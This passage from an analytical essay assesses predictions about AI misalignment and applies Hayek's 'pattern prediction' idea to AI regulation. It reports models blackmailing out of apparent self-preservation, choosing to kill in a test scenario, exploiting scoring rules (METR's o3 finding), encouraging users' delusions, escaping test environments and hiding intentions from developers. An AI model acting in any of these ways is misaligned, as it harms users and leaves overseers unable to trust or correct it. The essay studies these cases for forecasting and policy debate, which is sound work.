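They think these cases fit the theory that AIs have "alien drives", strange motives that usually, but not always, lead to helpful behaviour.

Barnett and colleagues call all six behaviours human rather than alien, and they also point out that the behaviours are rare. Their rarity matters because the list was not a random sample. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, a billion conversations contain about 1,000 such cases, so anyone could find six to list whichever theory is true. This objection doesn't apply to the killing scenario, where nine out of ten models showed the behaviour.

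According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic now thinks the blackmail came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This partly supports Barnett and colleagues, because people wrote the text. But the motive in these stories belongs to fictional machines, so neither "human" nor "alien" describes it well. Anthropic's explanation is also testable, because if it is right, a model trained without such stories should blackmail people less often in the same scenario.

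Other behaviour is harder to call human. Yudkowsky and Soares mention conversations between language models that turn into gibberish, and a Claude model that walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. S.K., who answered Barnett and colleagues' essay point by point, adds a GPT-4o persona obsessed with spirals that told users to post about it on Reddit. These are better examples of strangeness than the original six. They may still come from a lack of skill rather than a strange motive, and nobody cites an earlier prediction of them.

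### What the replies cost

Barnett and colleagues say the theory most naturally predicts that we would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which we rarely or never do. S.K. replies that no known model could take over or survive without people, so killing them would gain it nothing. This is a fair reading of the theory, in which an AI destroys humanity only once it is powerful enough. On that reading, however, the theory makes no prediction about open hostility in today's systems.

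S.K. also cites the *AI 2027* scenario, in which developers fail to notice that a model is misaligned because they can't read its reasoning. If weak AIs don't rebel and stronger ones hide their intentions, nothing we observe before a takeover could count against the theory. Its defenders can make it partly testable by predicting how an AI of intermediate ability would behave. They could predict, for example, that it will break small rules more often when it believes nobody is watching. An AI that valued the rules themselves would break them equally often either way.

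Another reply is that a friendly manner is poor evidence of a friendly motive in a model trained to have that manner. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a model that plays a sea captain doesn't become one. Barnett and colleagues object that we could explain away anyone's behaviour this way. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but that is implausible without specific evidence. The analogy leaves out the training, since nobody rewarded the coworker thousands of times for sharing cookies. But Barnett and colleagues are right that the mere possibility of a hidden motive isn't evidence that the model has one.

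If sinister behaviour would support the alien-drives theory, friendly behaviour must count against it, at least slightly. Suppose you give the theory a 50% chance and think a new test is equally likely to reveal sinister behaviour or not. If sinister behaviour would raise your confidence to 60%, its absence must lower it to 40%, because the two possibilities have to average out to what you believe now. In an ordinary chat, you might expect sinister behaviour only 1% of the time. Then even if it would raise your confidence to 90%, its absence would lower it only to 49.6%. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that everyday friendliness shows little, and right to recommend looking at strange and high-pressure situations instead. But good behaviour in those situations should count against their theory.

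They also warn that lessons from language models may not carry over to superintelligence, because AIs may modify themselves or developers may find new methods. If present models are a poor guide to later ones, friendly models are not good evidence against the theory, but the six incidents also lose their value as evidence.

Defenders of the alien-drives theory can also ask what the rival theory rules out. People blackmail, cheat, flatter and kill, so a theory that AIs have human drives rules out very little. It doesn't imply safety either. S.K. remarks that aligning AIs with human drives could be no easier than preventing Germans from endorsing Nazism. The stronger claim that AIs are easy to make nice does rule something out, and the incidents count against it. This reply doesn't weaken the alien-drives theory, but it doesn't give that theory any content, so both theories still need work.

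The last reply is that a claim can be true even if nobody can test it. Before telescopes, someone who claimed that other planets had moons would have been right but unable to show it, and a neighbour who claimed that other planets had cities would have seemed equally well supported. A claim that is hard to test therefore keeps whatever probability we gave it on other grounds. Anyone who uses this reply to defend a 90% chance of extinction must base that number on the argument's premises alone, without support from observation.

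### Did theorists expect human values to be hard to learn?

The best-documented dispute about a past prediction began with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It usually did what users meant, and it gave sensible answers to moral questions. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that researchers at MIRI should therefore conclude that alignment was easier than they had thought. Evaluating this argument requires separating three abilities:

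- Understanding: an AI can work out what people value.
- Specification: people have a usable function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
- Caring: an AI tries to bring about what people value.

Barnett claims that MIRI thought it would be hard both to specify human values and to make an AI care about them, and that GPT-4 represented great progress on specification. He explicitly denies that MIRI expected AI to fail to understand those values. An AI could understand our values yet give false answers about them or none, but GPT-4 correctly identifies good outcomes when we ask.

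The oldest text in the dispute is Yudkowsky's 2007 story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have an Outcome Pump, which makes whatever you specify more likely. It doesn't take instructions in English, so you give it her photograph and specify a greater distance between her and the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Forbidding explosions doesn't help, because she then falls from a window. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes "an entire human morality".

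In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that people were misrepresenting the story as a claim that superintelligences would struggle to understand human values. He wrote that it is about how complex those values are, which matters because somebody has to get an AI to want them. The text supports him on understanding, since the Outcome Pump has no mind. It also supports Barnett on specification, because the disaster happens when somebody fails to write down what they want.

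Later texts support Barnett more directly. In *The Value Learning Problem* (2016), Soares warned that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". Barnett also quotes the paper's claim that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

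MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, contains evidence for both sides. It says that writing out people's full intentions in machine-readable form is "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks. It also says that an AI smart enough to work out the intended goals would not be enough, because its developers must build it to pursue them. MIRI therefore did not invent the distinction between understanding goals and pursuing them in response to GPT-4. The agenda also suggests that AI could learn values from examples, much as it learns to recognize cats, so MIRI had not ruled out the kind of progress that followed.

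Barnett has good reason to say that MIRI treated specification as a serious problem in its own right, but it is less clear how much of that problem GPT-4 solved. One objection is that a short program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this brings us closer to alignment. Defenders of Barnett's view answer that a language model is fast enough to consult on every decision and can take in far more of the context. These advantages make the specification more useful, but they don't make an AI follow it. Another objection is that a model with more knowledge of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones, so good goals gain no advantage.

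Barnett also quotes a 2010 exchange that shows a clearer forecasting error. Somebody called controlling Earth's destiny "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Language models now handle English very well but do not control Earth's destiny, so the gap in difficulty was much larger than that remark suggests. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early, for instance before it matched people in general science ability. He called this an update to some of their models of AI.

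Barnett restated the point in a later review of his own post. Around 2015, he recalls, many people worried that an AI would follow a flawed goal rigidly. If told to make as many paperclips as possible, it would do so at any cost. Current language models usually do what the user meant. This is evidence against the older picture of how AI treats instructions, but much weaker evidence against the worry about rewards, because models do exploit the literal scoring rule on some tasks, as METR found with o3.

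If the hard part of alignment was always getting models to care, better moral answers from future models won't count against the theory, so its defenders need a separate test of caring. Yudkowsky and Soares point to ChatGPT, which can explain that encouraging a psychotic person's delusions is harmful but has encouraged such delusions in long conversations. They acknowledge that the model may lose access to this knowledge after hours of talk. A tester could check by asking it at that point whether its last answer was harmful. If it regularly said yes and then kept encouraging the delusions, lost knowledge would be a poor explanation. If models stopped encouraging delusions even under pressure, the claim that they know but don't care would lose support.

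### Why fitting old facts counts for less

None of the older texts named a system, a date and a test, so both sides had to reconstruct predictions after seeing the result. *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics* explains why such reconstructions are weak evidence. When the dollar rises, economists can credit expected interest rates, good manufacturing figures, political trouble abroad or traders taking profits, though far fewer people can predict the dollar's movements beforehand. Each explanation implies that the dollar would rise, so the rise gives no reason to prefer one to another.

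The problem is worse when the fact to be explained is vague. More theories can explain why the dollar rose than why it rose by exactly 2%. Similarly, strange motives, human motives, careless instructions and flawed rewards could each explain why a model behaved badly.

Old facts can be enough when no plausible rival explains them. Northcott's example is the German hyperinflation of 1923, which economists attribute to the rapid growth of the money supply. Old facts can also be enough when everyone accepts the theory and only needs to calculate a number. Astronomers can calculate the mass of a newly discovered moon of Jupiter from the motion of nearby objects because they already accept the theory of gravity. Neither exception covers the six incidents, since people dispute the theory and can explain the incidents in several ways.

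People can also make old facts look more decisive by refusing to consider some rival explanations. Northcott describes two explanations of why national income moves with the money supply, one from Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz in 1963 and the other from Jess Benhabib and Roger Farmer in 2000. Both fit the overall figures, but many economists prefer the later one because its households are fully rational, which is a requirement of orthodox theory rather than a finding from the data. Similarly, someone who assumes from the start that an AI's motives must be alien, or that they must be human, will find that almost any incident confirms the assumption.

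### A form to fill in beforehand

Forecasters can avoid much of this by writing down their predictions first, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. The form below has six entries and compares each claim with a rival's prediction. The alignment claim is that helpful behaviour only partly reflects what developers intend, so it will fail in strange and high-pressure settings. The optimistic claim comes from *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, which holds that models "just get better at following developer intent" as reinforcement learning increases. The tests and figures are illustrations, and those who made the claims might choose others.

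| Entry | Alignment claim | Optimistic claim |
|---|---|---|
| System | The most capable public models of three named developers on 1 July 2027 | An early and a late version of one model from a single reinforcement learning run, with the developer's usual safety training |
| Conditions | 1,000 unpublished scenarios that are long, strange or stressful, each paired with an ordinary version. Each tempts the model to do something that it has correctly said breaks its developer's rules | 2,000 unpublished tasks on which a model can raise its score by ignoring the developer's stated intent. Both versions get the same tools and instructions |
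| Expected kind of outcome | At least two models break the rules in more than 5% of the strange scenarios, and at least five times as often as in the ordinary ones | The late version follows the developer's intent at least as often as the early one |
| Forbidden outcomes | No model breaks the rules in more than 1% of the strange scenarios | The late version follows the developer's intent less often, by at least 5 percentage points |
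| Date | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| Rival's prediction | Training in helpfulness carries over, so every model stays below 1% in both kinds of scenario | More search against a flawed score produces more exploitation, so the share falls by at least 5 points |

Results between the expected and forbidden outcomes count for neither side, so that people don't argue over tiny differences. If the two versions were equally faithful to the developer's intent, a five-point fall across 2,000 independent tasks would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

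The testers have to keep the scenarios secret so that developers can't train on them. Before the test, they can publish a short code computed from the text, which lets them prove later that they didn't change the scenarios. Once the scenarios are public, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches, since even a small edit would change it.

The first test can't show whether a model's motives are alien or human, because people also break rules under pressure. Testers could put volunteers in the same scenarios and ask judges to guess whether a model or a volunteer committed each violation. If the judges could not tell the difference, this would favour Barnett and colleagues' reading.

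Both tests still depend on the assumption that later systems will resemble the ones tested. Forecasters should therefore state in advance which changes, such as a new training method, would make the result a poor guide to later systems. If they wait until a prediction has failed, they can use almost any change in AI as an excuse.

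## Acting on a pattern prediction

Hayek ended his Nobel lecture by comparing governing to gardening. A gardener knows that seedlings need light, water and decent soil, but not where each leaf will grow. Hayek wanted governments to provide the conditions in which good results tend to grow, instead of shaping each result as a craftsman would. He had already called this "cultivation" rather than control in his 1955 essay.

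Cultivation sometimes means not intervening. Officials who know that a price ceiling will produce a shortage know enough not to impose one, even if they can't say which shops would run out. But Hayek did not think governments should always hold back. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he wrote that banning certain poisonous substances or limiting working hours was compatible with competition, and that such measures should be judged by whether their gains exceeded their costs. He also accepted that prices don't reflect some harms to third parties, such as factory smoke.

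### The argument of 1974

Hayek's lecture also contains an argument against steering an economy towards chosen results. It has three premises:

- Dispersed knowledge: the right prices depend on facts scattered among countless people, and no authority can collect them all.
- A self-correcting order: the market uses these scattered facts better than any mechanism people have designed, so it brings supply and demand together if governments let it.
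- Coercive power: if people wrongly believe that some power would do good, an authority will probably get it, and using it will disrupt the market even if the power is not bad in itself.

The first premise is not enough on its own, because people who know too little to improve an economy by intervening also know too little to be sure that leaving it alone will turn out well. The second premise fills this gap, but it is itself a pattern prediction that holds only under certain conditions. One condition, which Hayek mentioned in the lecture, is that competition produces its results only among a fairly large number of people.

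Hayek's example of misused scientific prestige was *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Donella Meadows and colleagues built a computer model of population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources, and concluded that continued growth would probably end in a sudden decline within a hundred years. Hayek complained that the media gave the report enormous publicity and ignored "devastating" criticism from experts. Many economists objected that the model left out prices, which rise when a material becomes scarce and lead people to use less of it or find substitutes.

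However, Meadows and colleagues had written that their graphs showed only how the system tended to behave and were not exact predictions. They were making a pattern prediction too, so it would be unfair to say they claimed to know the particulars. The objection about prices is stronger, because a missing variable can reverse a result.

Hayek himself based firm policy advice on a pattern prediction. Relying on his theory of unemployment, he called it "very harmful" to act on the rival theory about total spending. He was willing to recommend a change of policy whose harms he could not calculate. Ending a policy usually requires less detailed knowledge than designing a new one, but it can still do a lot of damage.

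### Which premises hold for AI

The premise about dispersed knowledge applies well to the uses of AI. No official can know what more than a billion people will do with chatbots, or which uses will prove valuable. Knowledge about the dangers of a new model is less dispersed. Much of it is in the test results and training records of a few companies, and a law could require them to share it. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) suggests that AI may have "fundamentally changed the nature of the game" for Hayek's case against regulation. AI makes information easier to process, but Hayek thought the main obstacle was collecting it.

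The premise about self-correction holds for mistakes that customers notice and companies can undo, such as the ChatGPT update that flattered users. It is weaker when other people bear the harm. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) examines why markets and governments are both likely to spend too little on preventing extinction. Much of the benefit goes to future generations and other countries, which don't pay for it. Hayek's condition about numbers is also in doubt because only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

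Recent events support the premise about coercive power. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch them off for all its customers to comply. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, objects that a few officials acted on concerns they neither published nor explained. But the government used a power it already had, so blocking new AI laws would not have prevented the ban. The article calls for Congress to pass a law with clear standards instead.

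### Hayekian arguments against regulating AI

The economist Tyler Cowen made one of the best-known arguments about acting on a pattern prediction in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on Marginal Revolution in March 2023. It also appeared in The Free Press as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen considers every detailed scenario for AI, including human extinction, a distant possibility, and thinks that at some point "your inner Hayekian" has to take over. He concludes that we should go ahead with AI.

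Scott Alexander answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 33% and pointed out that a good outcome, which he also thought more likely, would not make the argument valid. He is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. But Cowen also argued that the relatively stable period most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so keeping things as they are is not a safe option. That argument needs evidence about what would happen without AI, which is also hard to predict.

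In *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, Depp, a lawyer at the Committee for Justice, applies the premise about dispersed knowledge directly. He argues that few experts foresaw what people would do with the internet or smartphones, and that rules based on today's guesses may prevent the experiments through which people learn. In the opening published by the International Center for Law and Economics, he asks whether government can regulate AI effectively at all and answers "no". The committee takes a milder position in its summary, denying that AI should exist in a "regulatory vacuum". The milder version is easier to defend, because a government can require people to report accidents without knowing how they will use a technology.

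Acemoglu and the economist John Cochrane have similar ideas about complexity but worry about different things. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* quotes a passage, which Cochrane criticizes, where Acemoglu warns that disrupting complex social relations can have "all kinds of unforeseen consequences". Acemoglu takes this as a reason to watch AI closely, while Cochrane worries about the unforeseen consequences of regulation. Sooran's *Cochrane’s Law* reports Cochrane's argument that most regulation comes after people have seen a change in action and better understand its benefits and drawbacks. Cochrane adds that planned regulation also suffers from "capture", in which the regulated companies gain control of the rules. Both AI and regulation disturb a complex system, so complexity alone can't settle this dispute, and it matters more which disturbance we can reverse.

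Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute defends "permissionless innovation", which the institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes as the view that experiments should proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. Under this rule, most pattern predictions about future systems would not justify restricting experiments, because they are neither concrete nor dated. The rule also assumes that we will see a near-term threat coming. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, mention forecasts that for over a decade repeatedly predicted that solar power's growth would level off, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. They take such errors as a sign that regulating AI will be hard, but the same errors also make it risky to wait.

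In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They recommend building resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from it. Governments could strengthen defences against cyberattacks, protect whistleblowers and hire technical experts. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organizations, partly because such restrictions concentrate power and make a single failure more damaging.

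Resilience suits pattern predictions well. A hospital that expects more cyberattacks can keep offline backups without knowing who will attack or how. But resilience cannot help if a disaster leaves nobody to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such an extreme outcome is likely, and their case for resilience depends partly on that judgment.

### When ruin is possible

The precautionary principle calls for protective measures before anyone has proved harm. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes a Hawaii bill that would require innovators to show that their AI does not cause harm. Reason objects that this would block any new technology. That worry is fair if developers have to prove that nothing can go wrong.

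In *The Precautionary Principle*, Nassim Taleb and co-authors (2014) proposed applying the principle only to ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone. They considered nuclear accidents usually local enough for ordinary risk management. They wrote mainly about genetically modified crops, which they thought did threaten ruin, though many scientists disagree. Applying their argument to AI extends it beyond their main subject.

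Part of the argument is that small risks add up. If each new model had an independent 1% chance of causing ruin, 70 models would together have about a 50% chance of causing it. But the risks may not be independent. If there is a 1% chance that every advanced model is fatal and a 99% chance that none is, the total risk stays at 1% no matter how many models developers build.

They also argue that ignorance of the details strengthens the case for caution. Suppose engineers calculate that the risk of ruin is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that their model is wrong and the real risk is one in a thousand. Allowing for that chance raises the overall risk to about 11 in a million, 11 times what the engineers calculated.

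This works because the original estimate was low. Doubt about an argument that gives a 90% risk will usually lower the estimate. Someone who distrusts all theories of AI should therefore be less confident both that AI is safe and that it will kill everyone.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids both acting and not acting, because both carry risks. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from side effects, but some may die without it. Similarly, stopping AI development could delay medical discoveries, while continuing could cause a catastrophe.

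Taleb and co-authors avoid much of this difficulty by limiting the principle to ruin, since delaying a drug would not end civilization. Sunstein himself accepted special precautions against catastrophe. The difficulty returns if both choices could lead to ruin. An authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere might become a permanent tyranny, and a world without advanced AI might be less able to stop a pandemic. Since people can imagine ruin from almost anything, each side has to describe a mechanism and the conditions it requires, then compare probabilities.

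### Is a halt intervention or restraint?

A government that forbids companies to train larger models is clearly intervening in a market, but someone who stops building a machine they don't understand is showing restraint. Which description we choose depends on whether we treat the government's inaction or the present state of technology as the default, so we can't settle the matter by calling a ban an intervention.

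Hayek's premises are more helpful. A halt requires little dispersed knowledge. A ban on training runs above a certain size, for example, doesn't depend on predicting which model would be dangerous or what people would use it for. It resembles a ban on a poison more than a plan for an industry. But a worldwide halt would require the power to inspect and punish, which is the kind of power Hayek feared.

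A company can also slow down by itself without coercing anyone. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development after AI models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Slowing down alone is harder than calling for a slower pace, because the company may lose customers to its rivals.

The length of a pause also matters. Developers can resume work after six months, having lost some time and money, but a halt lasting generations would cause losses that nobody could reverse, such as deaths from diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

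### When an uncertain probability is enough

Suppose a measure costs C and completely prevents a harm of 100C. If the probability of the harm without it is p, the measure is worth taking when p × 100C is greater than C, that is, when p is above 1%.

Now suppose we know only that p is between 0.1% and 10%. Prevention costs ten times the expected harm at 0.1% but only a tenth of it at 10%, so the range doesn't settle whether prevention is worthwhile. Real estimates can also fall on both sides of the break-even point, which is 1% here, as the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% for extinction would.

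It may be easier to learn more about the measure than about the probability:

| Harm compared with cost | Share of the risk removed | Prevention pays above | If p is between 0.1% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | All | 1% | Depends on p |
| 100 times | Half | 2% | Depends on p |
| 100 times | 5% | 20% | Never pays |
| 5 times | All | 20% | Never pays |
| 2,000 times | All | 0.05% | Always pays |

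A vague forecast can therefore be enough to justify a very cheap measure, but ineffective measures can be wasteful even when the danger is real. Prevention may also create new risks. If it has a 2% chance of causing an equally large harm, for instance by provoking a war, the threshold in the first row rises from 1% to 3%.

We can also give weights to the possible values of p. If p is either 0.1% or 10%, prevention is worthwhile for anyone who gives the higher value more than about a 9% chance, because their average for p is then above 1%. Someone undecided between the two values should therefore choose prevention.

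Better still, a test might reveal which value is right. Suppose both values are equally likely. Without the test, we would pay C for prevention in either case. With it, we would pay C half the time and accept an expected harm of 0.1C the other half, for an average of 0.55C. The test is therefore worth up to 0.45C, provided the result arrives before the harm does.

### A court and an imminent risk

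On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if the risk met these conditions:

- It is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people.
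- It comes from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department would have to make this case to a federal court. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who check the models.

Knowledge of a pattern might be enough to show that a harm is foreseeable. In the Scottish case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion. The House of Lords held their employer liable because burns were foreseeable, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion. A court that took the same approach to AI would ask only whether the kind of harm was foreseeable.

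The other conditions require particulars. A pattern prediction usually gives no date, so it can't show that a harm is imminent. It also can't show the size of the harm, which depends on what the model can reach. The department would need evidence about the model itself, for example that it had broken out of a test environment and attacked other computers. The pattern could then help the court see why this was likely to happen again after release.

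Misuse may be easier to prove than escape. If tests show that a model gives working instructions for a bioweapon, the department can argue that a few of the model's millions of users will probably want them. Insurers reason about death rates in a similar way. Whether a model will escape depends on how training arranged its weights, and an evaluator may see no sign of an escape before it happens.

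The standard of proof could also conflict with the threshold calculation. If the court required the harm to be more likely than not, a 10% chance of a harm 100 times as large as the harm from blocking would not meet the standard, although blocking would prevent ten times as much expected harm as it caused. The draft tells the court to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. The calculation also requires an estimate of the harm of leaving the model available, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes, in Hashim's account, that the draft does not tell the court to consider that harm.

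Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended a demanding standard for halting a model because that power is substantial and could be abused. He compared the procedure to emergency action on workplace safety and chemical risks, and agreed that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas some mistakes with advanced AI can't be undone, so he would take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

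The June order against Fable 5 supports Cimino's worry about abuse. But Mowshowitz also thinks the order was badly handled, and wants a formal procedure that companies can quickly challenge in court. A short block pending a hearing would address both concerns fairly well. If the government is wrong, the company loses some weeks of sales, and if the government is right, the court has time to examine the evidence. The block would have to expire unless the court renewed it.

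### Rules that need only patterns

Other rules don't require anyone to predict a particular disaster, because somebody supplies the particulars later:

| Rule | Pattern behind it | Who supplies the particulars |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Models trained on a flawed score may exploit the flaw | Evaluators, by planting flaws and watching what the model does |
| Reporting | Serious failures often follow smaller ones of the same kind | Developers, after each incident |
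| Liability | Companies take more care if they pay for the harm they cause | Courts, after the harm |

These are close to what Hayek meant by cultivation, since the government sets general conditions and leaves the details to people who can discover them. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill of this type before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk.

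Such rules can still fail. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developers they check, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The claim about proxies supports the same expectation, because an audit is a proxy for safety and a company that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators, which would make lenient ones harder to find.

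Reporting works best if the law names kinds of events that people can recognize. Anthropic's draft would give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but they would first have to decide whether the risk was imminent. A duty to report every case where a model left its test environment would require less judgment and would also give regulators data on small failures.

Rules based on patterns also need revising as the particulars become known. *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, quotes Hayek to argue against assuming that a diligent agency can get a rule right the first time. Hashim criticizes Anthropic's draft for never allowing the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If regulators know as little as Hayek thought, this is a serious fault, because only Congress could correct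 a mistake.

Cimino says the draft would leave companies liable for harm. Under liability, a court can rule after the facts are known, but the threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A developer with $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, and no lawsuit would be possible after human extinction.
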